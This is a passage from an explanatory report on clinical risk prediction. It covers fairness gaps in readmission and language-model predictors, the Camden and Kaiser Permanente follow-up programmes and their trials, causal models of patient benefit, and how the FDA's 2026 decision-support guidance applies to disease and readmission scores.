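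The date of a diagnosis code can also be misleading. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the date of the first code for type 2 diabetes with the date of the first explicit mention in the notes. The dates differed for 25% of patients at a private hospital and 44% in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database used for CPLLM. If the code comes later, notes written before the coded diagnosis may already state that the patient has diabetes.

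A hospital can reduce these problems by linking its records to those of other hospitals or insurers, and by checking predictions against data other than the label. For readmission, it could use deaths at home, emergency visits and test results. For diabetes, it could test a random sample of patients who have no diagnosis code, including some with low predicted risk.

### Readmission models by race, income, insurance and language

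The 2022 review *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* found that no external validation of LACE, the HOSPITAL score or two other readmission models had compared performance for Black and white patients. Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, using 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida. They tested LACE, a shortened HOSPITAL score and the model behind Medicare's hospital-wide readmission measure, both with its original weights and after retraining.

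The table gives some of the results, with the figure for white patients first. The missed-case rate is the share of readmitted patients whom the model did not flag.

| Model | State | ROC-AUC | Missed-case rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | Maryland | 0.68, 0.68 | 72%, 63% | 11%, 16% |
| LACE | Florida | 0.67, 0.68 | 71%, 60% | 12%, 18% |
| Medicare model, original | Maryland | 0.65, 0.67 | 34%, 24% | 43%, 54% |
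| Medicare model, original | Florida | 0.63, 0.68 | 47%, 28% | 34%, 47% |
| Medicare model, retrained | Maryland | 0.74, 0.74 | 31%, 26% | 31%, 35% |
| Medicare model, retrained | Florida | 0.68, 0.72 | 41%, 28% | 30%, 38% |

The models ranked risk at least as well for Black patients as for white patients, and every model missed a larger share of readmissions among white patients. The models also missed fewer cases and produced more false positives among patients from low-income areas than among others. At face value, these results suggest the models favour Black and poorer patients.

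Wang and colleagues advise against that reading. Black and low-income patients had more chronic illness and longer stays, so some of the "false positives" may have needed hospital care and not received it. White and higher-income patients may return to hospital more readily when their risk is low, and a model would tend to miss those returns. The data are not sufficient to determine how much of the gap these explanations account for. Retraining on local patients narrowed the racial gap in missed cases in both states, but the gap still varied widely between hospitals.

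The study provides little evidence about calibration. Wang and colleagues describe every model's fit as excellent because a standard test gave P values below 0.001, but a low P value on that test indicates poor fit. With so many patients, even a trivial misfit would produce a low P value. In every group, the Brier score matches the share of patients misclassified, so Wang and colleagues appear to have calculated it from yes-or-no flags instead of probabilities.

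The gaps between patient groups also depend on the measure in two newer readmission models, both built on MIMIC-IV. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports ROC-AUC gaps of 0.011 by race and 0.030 by insurance, and a gap of 3.4 percentage points in missed cases by race. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) found that the model ranked patients by risk broadly as well in each group, but its error rates at a fixed threshold varied between groups.

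There is less evidence on gaps between language groups. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* tested a score that predicts death in intensive care, not readmission. The score's ROC-AUC was 0.73 for patients who did not speak English and 0.77 for those who did, with similar calibration. Calibration was worst for the 347 patients whose language was not recorded. Their odds of death were about three times the predicted odds, perhaps because some were too ill to answer questions. A subgroup test that excludes patients with missing details would not detect this error.

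### Language models that predict risk

The version of NYUTron fine-tuned on admission notes ranked Black and white patients about equally well, but other language models have shown larger gaps. Chaturvedi and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to predict type 2 diabetes from clinical notes. On MIMIC-IV, its sensitivity was 32 percentage points lower for Asian patients than for everyone else, 16 points higher for Black patients and 19 points higher for women. At the private hospital, it was 6 points higher for both Black patients and women.

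The MIMIC-IV test set had 291 patients, of whom 147 had diabetes, and Asian patients were a small minority. If ten Asian patients had diabetes, detecting one more case would raise the model's sensitivity for that group by ten percentage points. The result is not a reliable estimate of the gap, but it is a good reason to test the model on more Asian patients.

Adding demographic details to the input improved the language models' overall performance but had unpredictable effects on the gaps between patient groups. At the private hospital, the gaps by sex and race widened. On MIMIC-IV, the gap by sex narrowed, while predictions favoured Black patients less and white and especially Asian patients more. A hospital therefore cannot assume that adding or removing demographic terms will make a predictor fairer.

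Wang and colleagues recommend leaving race out of a model's inputs unless it is a biological or clinical risk factor for the outcome, and *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* cites growing evidence that including it can worsen health inequities. But leaving it out can make predictions too low for a group whose extra risk the other inputs do not capture. In MIMIC-IV patients with heart failure, for example, *Association Between Social Determinants of Health and Readmission Outcomes in Heart Failure* found 37% higher odds of readmission for Black patients than for white patients after adjustment for other factors. Checking calibration by race would show whether predictions are too low for a group, even if race is not an input.

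Prompts can also change the gaps between patient groups. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, tested a general model without fine-tuning. Their method adds to the prompt a similar past case that the model got wrong and its correct outcome. This raised ROC-AUC from 0.806 to 0.873 and cut the differences by sex, and some of those between Black and white patients, by more than 90%. A hospital should therefore repeat its subgroup tests whenever it changes a prompt.

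A small gap between patient groups is not enough to recommend a model, since even random scores would have no gap except by chance. Zhang and colleagues note that in the study by Brown and colleagues, GPT-4 had smaller gaps than conventional models but predicted less accurately.

The wording of notes could introduce bias even if the input never states a patient's race. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* cites studies showing that negative or stigmatising language may vary with patients' race and influence their later care. The researchers could not test their models for this bias because the organisations controlling the data would not let them link notes to patients. Hospitals need to arrange such links before anyone can compare a model's results between patient groups.

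### Bias in chat answers

Many studies of bias test how a general model would treat an invented patient. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) gave nine models case descriptions in neutral or stigmatising language, and all nine tended to recommend less intensive care when the language was stigmatising. This shows that wording can affect a language model's answers, but not how it would affect a fine-tuned model's readmission score. A phrase suggesting that a patient refuses medicine might raise the score, because such patients may return more often.

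*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations. The choice of model and settings affected the answers far more than the patient's race or sex did. For the same reference patient, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%. Young recommends reporting a *noise floor*, or how much a model's answers vary when nothing relevant has changed.

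To adapt this method to a risk predictor, hospitals can replace stigmatising phrases in past notes with neutral ones, rescore the notes, and compare the changes in score with those caused by harmless rewording. This would show whether the stigmatising wording affects the score, but hospitals would need patients' outcomes to tell which score is more accurate.

### Equal PPV with unequal error rates

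Suppose a predictor has a PPV of 30% and a sensitivity of 60% in each of two groups of 1,000 patients that differ only in their base rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 15% | 25% |
| Returning patients | 150 | 250 |
| Returning patients flagged | 90 | 150 |
| Other patients flagged | 210 of 850 | 350 of 750 |
| False-positive rate | 25% | 47% |

The general formula, with b as the base rate, is

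false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × sensitivity × (1 − PPV)/PPV

If PPV and sensitivity are the same in both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false-positive rate. Reducing Group B's false-positive rate to 25% without losing sensitivity would leave about 185 false positives and raise its PPV to 45%. Flagged patients would then have a 45% risk in Group B and a 30% risk in Group A. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) cites proofs that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal base rates.

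Base rates often differ widely between patient groups. *Short-term rehospitalization across the spectrum of age and insurance types* found that among US patients aged 45 to 65, 22.3% of those on Medicaid were rehospitalized within 30 days, compared with 11.6% of those with private insurance.

The conflict also appears in the Maryland data. Using the rates reported by Wang and colleagues, LACE's positive predictive value works out at about 24% for white patients and 25% for Black patients, but its error rates differ more between the groups. It missed 72% of white patients' readmissions and 63% of Black patients', and its false-positive rates were 11% and 16%, respectively.

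### Which measure should be equal

Obermeyer and colleagues focus on calibration, which means that patients with the same score should have the same average need, whatever their race. This suits a programme with limited places, because equally needy patients then have the same claim to help. Whether an algorithm meets this standard depends on the label used to measure need, and the cost algorithm met it for cost but not for health.

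Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, argue that readmission models should have equal missed-case rates across patient groups. Many factors that drive readmission, such as unstable housing and poor transport, are more common in disadvantaged groups. A false positive mostly wastes staff time, but if a model misses more high-risk patients in one of these groups, those patients go without the help intended to close the gap between groups.

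The Florida results show a difficulty with this position. The retrained Medicare model missed 41% of readmissions among white patients and 28% among Black patients. To equalise these rates without making more calls, a hospital would have to lower the threshold for white patients and raise it for Black patients. Some Black patients would then no longer be called, while white patients with a lower predicted risk would be. If the records also undercount Black patients' need for care, the change would harm them more. Anti-discrimination duties may also restrict separate thresholds by race.

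In tests on synthetic data, Roy and colleagues found that using a separate threshold for each group reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 runs. Recalibrating each group separately improved calibration but narrowed the error gap in only 19 runs. Fixing one measure may therefore not improve the other.

A third option is to flag the same share of each group. Wang and colleagues reject this for readmission because the groups' base rates differ. They recommend using gaps in error rates to compare models and decide what to investigate, rather than trying to bring them to zero.

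Calibration within each group is probably the best starting point for allocating follow-up calls, as long as the hospital has checked that the label reflects need. Missed cases still matter, because a well-calibrated model can fail to identify the patients in a group who most need a call.

### How many patients a subgroup test needs

Only readmitted patients count towards sensitivity, and a group of 200 discharges with a 15% base rate has about 30 of them. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) calculates a lower limit for a measured proportion m in a group of n patients:

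m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

A sensitivity of 60% measured on 30 readmitted patients has a lower limit of 45% and an upper limit of 75%. This range neither shows that sensitivity is above 50% nor rules out 70%. What the hospital does next depends on whether it assumes the model is fair or unfair until shown otherwise. With 300 readmitted patients, the limits narrow to 55% and 65%.

Comparing two groups takes more data. A hospital needs about 390 readmitted patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 60% and 50%. At a 15% readmission rate, that means about 2,600 discharges per group. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 10,200 discharges per group.

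If one group is large, the other can be somewhat smaller, and *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to plan for unequal groups. In a hospital with 1,000 discharges a month, a group that makes up a tenth of patients would take 14 months to reach the 1,400 or so discharges needed to detect the ten-point difference. Detecting the five-point difference would take nearly five years, and the model or the care might change in that time. For small groups, hospitals will usually have to pool data with other hospitals, then check that the pooled result doesn't hide a local problem.

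A test that finds no significant gap may have had too few patients to detect one. In synthetic data, Roy and colleagues found that whether a gap reached significance was more closely related to its size relative to the smallest gap the test could detect than to its raw size. Hospitals should therefore report the number of events in each group, the confidence interval for the gap, and the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected.

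## The Camden and Kaiser Permanente programmes: whether acting on predicted risk helps patients

A predictor that ranks patients well, gives accurate probabilities and is fair across groups still helps nobody if the follow-up it triggers does not work. Two US programmes tested follow-up for high-risk patients on a large scale. In Camden, New Jersey, intensive support after discharge did not reduce readmissions among patients with very high hospital use. In northern California, the health system Kaiser Permanente used an hourly risk score to send nurses to ward patients who were getting worse, and fewer of those patients died. Neither programme used a language model, and Camden's did not use a predictive model.

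### The Camden trial

The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers built its programme for "super-utilizers", patients who are repeatedly admitted to hospital. Other cities copied the approach, known as hotspotting, before anyone had tested it in a randomised trial. The evidence then was a before-and-after comparison of spending on 36 patients and a study of 149 participants with matched controls.

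The Coalition chose patients by their past use of hospitals, not by a model's prediction. Staff searched hospital records for adults with at least two chronic conditions and at least one other admission in the previous six months. Eligible patients also had at least two further difficulties, such as homelessness, drug use, mental illness or taking five or more medicines.

*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the programme or to usual care. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited the programme's patients at home, went with them to medical appointments and helped them apply for benefits. The average patient received 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls, and about half stayed in the programme for more than 90 days.

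Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme's patients and 61.7% of the control group had returned to hospital. After adjustment, the readmission rate was 0.8 percentage points higher with the programme than with usual care, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.0 points lower to 7.6 points higher. Days in hospital and deaths did not differ significantly either. More of the programme's patients received food assistance, however, and *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States*, by the research centre J-PAL, lists a later paper reporting better care coordination.

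A before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look very successful. The share of its patients with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. But the control group's share fell by about as much. The entry rule produced both falls. Every patient needed an earlier admission in the six months before enrolment to qualify, so the starting rate was 100% and could only fall. A baseline of 12 to 18 months before enrolment would have shown a 29-point rise.

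### Regression to the mean

When researchers choose a group because its members had extreme measurements, the group's next measurement tends to be closer to the average, an effect called *regression to the mean*. In an invented town of 1,000 people, 900 are fairly healthy and have a 10% chance of being admitted to hospital in any six-month period. The other 100 are chronically ill and have a 60% chance. Nobody's health changes and nobody gets extra help.

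| | People | In hospital in the first six months | Of these, in hospital again in the next six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly healthy | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| Chronically ill | 100 | 60 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 45 |

If a programme enrolled the 150 people with an admission and did nothing, their admission rate would still fall from 100% to 30%. The town's overall rate would stay at 15%, because 105 people who were not admitted in the first period would be admitted in the second. Past admissions do help predict future ones, since the other 850 people have a risk of only 12%, but most of the 150 were fairly healthy people who had had a bad six months.

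A calibrated predictor would allow a fairer comparison. It would predict that 45 of the 150 patients would return, and the hospital could compare that with the number who actually did. This works only while the predictor stays calibrated, and the Veterans Affairs models did not stay calibrated.

### Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor

Every hour, the Advance Alert Monitor estimates a ward patient's chance of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. It is a logistic regression whose inputs include vital signs, laboratory tests and chronic illnesses, and it raises an alert when the risk reaches 8%. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.82 and a sensitivity of 49%, with about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

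To limit alert fatigue, Kaiser did not show ward staff the scores. Specially trained nurses in a remote centre received each alert, reviewed the patient's record and contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assessed the patient and called the physician, who could begin a rescue protocol, arrange a move to intensive care or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurses then checked that staff had carried out the agreed steps. Rapid-response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients of their own. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes a different arrangement at Stanford Hospital, where alerts from the hospital's own deterioration model went straight to the patient's nurse and physician.

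After a pilot at two hospitals, Kaiser introduced the system in stages at its other 19 between August 2016 and January 2019. Hospitals still waiting for the system provided the comparison. Escobar and colleagues calculated past scores for every hospital to identify patients who would have triggered an alert had the system been running.

| | System running | System not yet running |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays that reached the alert threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
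| Deaths within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Admitted to intensive care during the stay | 17.7% | 20.9% |

After adjustment for illness, hospital and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system running (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Escobar and colleagues put the absolute difference at 3.8 percentage points, or one fewer death for about every 26 patients with an alert. The extra attention to these patients did not seem to harm those who never reached the alert threshold, since deaths among them did not rise.

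Regression to the mean cannot easily explain this result, because patients in both groups had crossed the same threshold. Other explanations remain possible, because Kaiser used a random order only for the first three hospitals and scheduled the other 16 by logistics and geography. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in treatments or in how staff measured vital signs, so it is unclear what saved the patients. They could not rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture.

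The analysis may also have favoured the system slightly, because it counted patients whose 30 days were not yet over as survivors, and by the last month of the study every hospital had the system. Some of the steepest falls in death rates were at hospitals that started last. At one that joined in November 2018, the death rate fell from 15% to 6%, but the later figure is based on only 191 stays.

### Why the results may differ

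The Kaiser alert gave staff a specific, urgent task. A deteriorating patient may need fluids, antibiotics or intensive care, all of which the hospital can provide on site. Camden's teams had to find discharged patients, some of whom had no stable housing or phone, and connect them with services that were often full. The programme aimed for a home visit within five days and a medical appointment within seven, but only 28% of patients got both on time.

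Kaiser's programme could also affect its outcome more directly. Its nurses acted hours before a patient might collapse, while Camden's teams tried to keep patients with complicated lives out of hospital for six months. Closer monitoring at home can even lead to a readmission if a nurse finds a problem that needs hospital care.

Differences in study design may explain part of the contrast. Camden's trial was randomised but small, and its confidence interval includes a fall of up to six percentage points. The Kaiser study was large enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points but was more open to bias. Kaiser also added nurses, training and rescue protocols along with its score, so the study cannot separate the value of the prediction from that of the nurses.

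Studies of other deterioration alerts suggest that their effect depends heavily on how staff respond. Escobar and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues in which alerts shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. At another hospital system, an automated score changed neither deaths nor transfers, and ward nurses largely ignored it. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* found six studies of deployed predictors that reported deaths in hospital. Deaths fell in four, but only one of the falls was statistically significant.

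A newer trial was more encouraging. According to NEJM Journal Watch, it randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use or not use a warning system based on nurses' documentation. In-hospital deaths were 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death per 250 admissions. The trial suggests that a system using nurses' records may help patients, perhaps by bringing a nurse's worry to a doctor's attention sooner, even though clinicians' suspicions in the record can inflate a predictor's measured accuracy, as with sepsis.

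### Risk and benefit

A risk predictor estimates a patient's risk under usual care. A hospital deciding whom to help also needs to know how much the help would change that risk. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) compares two hypothetical patients. One has a 60% risk of readmission, which a programme would lower by 10 percentage points, and the other has a 30% risk, which it would lower by 20. If the programme has only one place left, giving it to the lower-risk patient prevents more readmissions.

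The same can happen in the earlier example of 1,000 discharges, where the hospital can phone 300 patients. Without calls, 90 of the 300 patients in the high-risk band return, as do 40 of the 300 in the middle band. Suppose calls prevent one in ten returns in the high band, where many patients are too ill for a call to help, and half of the returns in the middle band. Phoning the high band then prevents 9 readmissions, and phoning the middle band prevents 20. A list that put the middle band first would prevent more readmissions, despite having a lower ROC-AUC for readmission. Its net benefit would also be lower, because the formula gives equal value to flagging every patient who returns.

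At 6 a.m. on the planned day of discharge, software in Kaiser Permanente's Transitions Program calculates each patient's risk of readmission or death within 30 days. Patients at 25% or more get an early call from a case manager, help in arranging a doctor's appointment and at least weekly calls for a month. Those at 45% or more get more frequent calls. *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) linked the programme to fewer readmissions, and *Kaiser Permanente Transitions program shows encouraging results* (Kaiser Permanente Division of Research) puts the reduction in risk at 10%. There was some evidence of fewer deaths, but only among medium-risk patients. Early analyses suggested that the programme was somewhat less effective at preventing readmissions in the highest-risk patients.

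### Models that predict benefit

For a patient with characteristics x, the quantity of interest is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where Y(1) is the outcome with the programme, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and 1 means readmission. A value of −0.06 means that the programme lowers the risk by six points. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so a model has to compare similar patients who did and did not receive the help. NYUTron's reviewers judged preventability by reading notes, whereas this method estimates it from the difference that a particular programme made.

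Marafino and colleagues used a causal forest, a variant of the random forest. Each tree splits patients into groups so as to separate those whom the programme helps a lot from those whom it helps little. If 18% of untreated patients in a group are readmitted and 12% of treated ones are, the estimated effect for that group is −6 percentage points. The method forms the groups using one set of patients and measures the effects in another, so that chance differences in the first set are not counted as effects of the programme.

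A simpler method trains one risk model on treated patients and another on untreated patients, then subtracts their predictions. Both models must be well calibrated. If they predict a 15% risk with the programme and an 18% risk without it, the estimated benefit is three percentage points, but errors of up to two points in each model could change it to anything between −1 and 7.

Both methods need treated and untreated patients of every kind, with no hidden differences between them. A randomised trial provides this by design. Kaiser had only records from before and after its roll-out, and the programme had not routinely taken patients with a risk below 25%, so any estimate of the benefit to these lower-risk patients had to rely heavily on patterns among sicker ones. Even a trial needs many patients, because detecting a difference in effect between two halves of the patients takes about four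 times as many as detecting an average effect of the same size.

Marafino and colleagues estimated that the programme was preventing 1,210 readmissions a year and that choosing patients by predicted benefit could prevent up to 4,458. The hospital would then need to enrol 23 patients to prevent one readmission, instead of 33.

### Kaiser's randomised test of predicted benefit

Kaiser ran a randomised trial at 19 hospitals between May and December 2022. Software selected patients with a predicted readmission risk below 25% but a high predicted benefit from the Transitions Program, and randomly assigned 9,959 of them to the programme or to usual care. Within 30 days, 7.7% of the programme group and 8.2% of the usual-care group returned to hospital (relative risk 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.07).

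If the half-point difference is real, the programme must take on about 200 such patients to prevent one readmission. At the most favourable end of the confidence interval, the number is nearly 70. The projected figure of 23 is much lower, though it covered patients at all levels of risk and so is not strictly comparable. Case managers cancelled some referrals and some patients declined, which would weaken any effect, but an analysis that allowed for this gave almost the same result, 0.95. Reliably detecting a true difference of half a point would take about 47,000 patients in each group.

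The trial could not show whether the benefit model chose the right patients. Everyone in it had a high predicted benefit, so the trial could not test whether the programme had a smaller effect on patients with a low predicted benefit.

Kaiser's evaluators also cited a fall in the ratio of actual to expected readmissions as support for the programme. The ratio was 0.97 before the trial, 0.79 during it and 0.81 afterwards. Something else, such as calibration drift, probably caused most of the fall. Only about half of the patients in the trial were assigned to the programme, so the 6% effect estimated from the randomised result would have lowered the ratio by about 3%, but it fell by 19%. The ratio also did not fall further when Kaiser extended the programme to every eligible patient.

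Records from before the trial were misleading in the opposite direction, because they made the programme look harmful. Among similar low-risk patients, those case managers had referred to the programme were 15% more likely to return to hospital or die than the rest, even after adjustment. Case managers had presumably picked patients who worried them for reasons the data did not capture. A hospital that relied on those records could have cancelled a harmless and possibly useful programme.

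### The missing trials of language models

No one, including NYUTron's developers, appears to have published a randomised trial in which a fine-tuned language model chose patients for help to prevent readmission. NYU Langone reports that doctors can already use a separate tool in the record system to predict which patients will need nursing care after discharge. One of the tool's developers hopes for a randomised trial that shows the prediction for some patients and hides it for others.

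Conventional readmission models are often at the same stage. In *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed one from 41,935 discharges at a hospital in Taiwan and tested it on later patients. They state that ranking patients by risk does not identify who will benefit from a particular kind of help. The model did not trigger the care in the nursing records they describe, so those records show at most that a future programme is feasible.

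The *Hotspotters Project* in the Netherlands will test support similar to Camden's on about 200 patients at 20 primary care practices. An algorithm or the local care team identifies the patients, who must have had at least two episodes of acute care in the past year. All of them get usual care for two to eight months before the programme starts. Because the entry rule again selects people after a year of heavy care use, their use will probably fall even if the programme has no effect. The different waiting times should help the researchers separate that fall from the programme's effect.

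A hospital that already phones high-risk patients could test more directly whether a language model selects patients better than its existing risk score. It could use each to list 300 patients, then randomise only those who appear on only one list. If the lists share 240 names, the choice of predictor affects 60 patients on each list, and including the 240 shared patients would dilute the result.

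### Three devices out of 1,357

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence on patient outcomes for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and followed links from the FDA's device summaries to a public register of trials.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
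|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted on the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial published in a journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another substitute as their main outcome, rather than a patient-centred outcome such as death, serious illness, readmission, quality of life or ability to function. Only nine of the 34 reported any results by subgroup.

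The true number is probably higher than three. Abulibdeh and colleagues may have missed trials that the FDA summaries did not link to, unregistered studies and companies' private data. They also did not compare AI devices with devices that do not use AI, so the count does not show that AI is worse than other medical technology. The list of authorised devices is also still growing, and Youn analysed 1,430 authorised by the end of 2025. The share is 0.2%, and correcting for these problems is unlikely to make it large.

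The lack of outcome trials matters less when an effective treatment already exists for what a device detects. Radiology devices make up 78% of the list, and for some of them accuracy may be enough. If software finds the same fractures as a radiologist, for example, there is already evidence that treating those fractures works. Readmission predictors have no such established treatment, as Camden showed. The count excludes predictors that hospitals use without FDA authorisation.

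### The case for release without a trial

Abulibdeh and colleagues want a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, then a trial of at least 2,000 that measures patient outcomes. Developers reasonably object that trials are expensive and that the company may have replaced the software by the time one ends. A follow-up call is also unlikely to hurt anyone, and hospitals already choose patients by clinical judgement or by scores such as LACE, so a new predictor need only improve on those. Delay can also lead to avoidable deaths. If the Advance Alert Monitor really lowers mortality, patients at the last Kaiser hospital to adopt it went without that protection for more than two years after the first hospital started.

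Even a trial of 2,000 patients may be too small to show whether a follow-up programme reduces readmissions. With 1,000 patients in each group and a readmission rate of 15%, it could reliably detect only a fall of about four percentage points or more, to 11% or lower. A fall of two points would be a good result for most follow-up programmes.

These objections are better reasons to run cheaper trials than to run none. Kaiser had too few implementation teams to start at 19 hospitals at once. Choosing the whole order at random would not have increased the average delay, and it would have made the result much more convincing. Escobar and colleagues lacked the technical means and the approval to randomise individual patients, but they noted in 2020 that doing so had recently become feasible. In its 2022 test, Kaiser randomised individual patients within the ordinary record system and enrolled almost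 10,000 in seven months.

Frequent model updates are a weaker objection to running trials than they seem, because a trial of an old version remains informative if the new version flags nearly the same patients and staff respond in the same way. If the new version flags very different patients, the hospital has a new reason to test it.

Calls and home visits also take staff away from other patients, even when they do no direct harm. Camden's teams spent years on intensive support that did not reduce readmissions, and earlier before-and-after figures had encouraged other cities to offer the same support. When a readmission predictor is used only to add phone calls, a sensible compromise is to release it after a successful silent test and randomise which patients get calls while places are scarce. A hospital that wants to use low scores to withdraw follow-up that patients already receive should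 run a randomised trial first.

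## The FDA's 2026 guidance applied to disease and readmission predictors

US medical device rules apply to a risk predictor only if it legally counts as a device, and even then the FDA may choose not to enforce them. Under guidance the FDA issued in January 2026, companies can sell many long-term risk scores without FDA review, but the agency still oversees urgent alerts. A 30-day readmission score falls between these two categories, and the FDA's examples don't make clear how the agency would treat it. Decision-support software falls outside device law only if a clinician can review the basis for its output, which can be difficult with a language model.

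### The four criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including some that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in the version dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the law's four criteria. Software must meet all of them to stay outside the definition:

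1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
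4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information and a stream of readings from a glucose monitor as a pattern. Vital signs taken at separate visits generally do not form a pattern, though the FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information and patterns. The inputs of CPLLM and NYUTron look acceptable under this distinction, because CPLLM uses mainly descriptions of diagnoses and NYUTron uses discharge notes, which closely resemble the discharge summaries on the FDA's list.

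### Risk scores before and after January 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which failed the third criterion and made the software a device. Under the 2026 guidance, a single specific output still fails that criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. Agency staff confirmed at a public meeting in March that this enforcement discretion can cover software whose only output is a risk score, according to the transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

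A score that benefits from this policy is still legally a device. The FDA could withdraw the policy by revising its guidance, without a change in the law. Enforcement discretion is not evidence that a score works well, because a company can release one without showing the agency its calibration, false alarms or results in different patient groups.

In 2022 the FDA considered the urgency of a decision under the third criterion. It now considers urgency only under the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry has no time for review. The agency published the new guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January to delete leftover references to urgency under the third criterion. Urgency still decides many of the cases in the table.

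| Software in the FDA's examples | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Enforcement discretion | One appropriate output |
| The same risk for the next 24 hours | FDA oversight | Too little time for review |
| Risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Enforcement discretion | Supports planning before surgery |
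| Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | FDA oversight | Too little time for review |
| Heart-failure hospitalisation, from data such as daily heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure | FDA oversight | Specific output, time-critical |
| Signs of deterioration, from hourly oxygen and heart rate | FDA oversight | Analyses a pattern, time-critical |
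| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | FDA oversight | Specific output, time-critical |

Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said at the March meeting that software predicting harm within 24 hours, as in the example, does not always fail the fourth criterion. The outcome depends on whether the clinician has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation.

### A kidney-disease score and a respiratory alert

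Suppose a company sells a score for the five-year risk of chronic kidney disease, calculated from age, blood pressure, diabetes and routine kidney tests. This score closely resembles the long-term cardiovascular score. A doctor has weeks to consider the result, so it should qualify for enforcement discretion if the company explains the basis of the score well enough. Adding genetic variants with no established link to kidney disease would bring the score back under FDA oversight.

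CPLLM's kidney disease predictor would be harder to classify under the guidance because its predictions have no set time frame. A company would have to specify a time frame and an intended use before anyone could judge how urgent the resulting decision is.

An alert that a ward patient will develop respiratory failure within six hours is much easier to classify. Like the sepsis alarm, it warns of a life-threatening condition, and staff must act at once. If it used hourly oxygen readings, it would also be analysing a pattern. It would no longer do so if nurses' notes replaced those readings and a language model replaced the usual regression. But it would still be a device under FDA oversight, because the warning would be just as urgent.

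### The readmission score

A 30-day readmission score has features of both groups. Suppose software reads the discharge note once and shows a nurse the patient's risk. The nurse then decides over the next day or two whether to arrange follow-up. The input is ordinary medical information, and the nurse has time to review it. The transplant example also shows that the FDA accepts some predictions of outcomes months ahead for planning care.

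The heart-failure example supports the opposite conclusion. That software also predicts a return to hospital, and the FDA classes its output as specific and time-critical. One likely reason is that it analyses daily measurements so that staff can step in before the patient gets worse. A score calculated once at discharge prompts a slower response. But the FDA does not state how far ahead the heart-failure software predicts, so the example does not show how far ahead a prediction can look and still count as time-critical. A readmission product that kept updating its score at home from a wearable sensor would closely resemble the heart-failure software.

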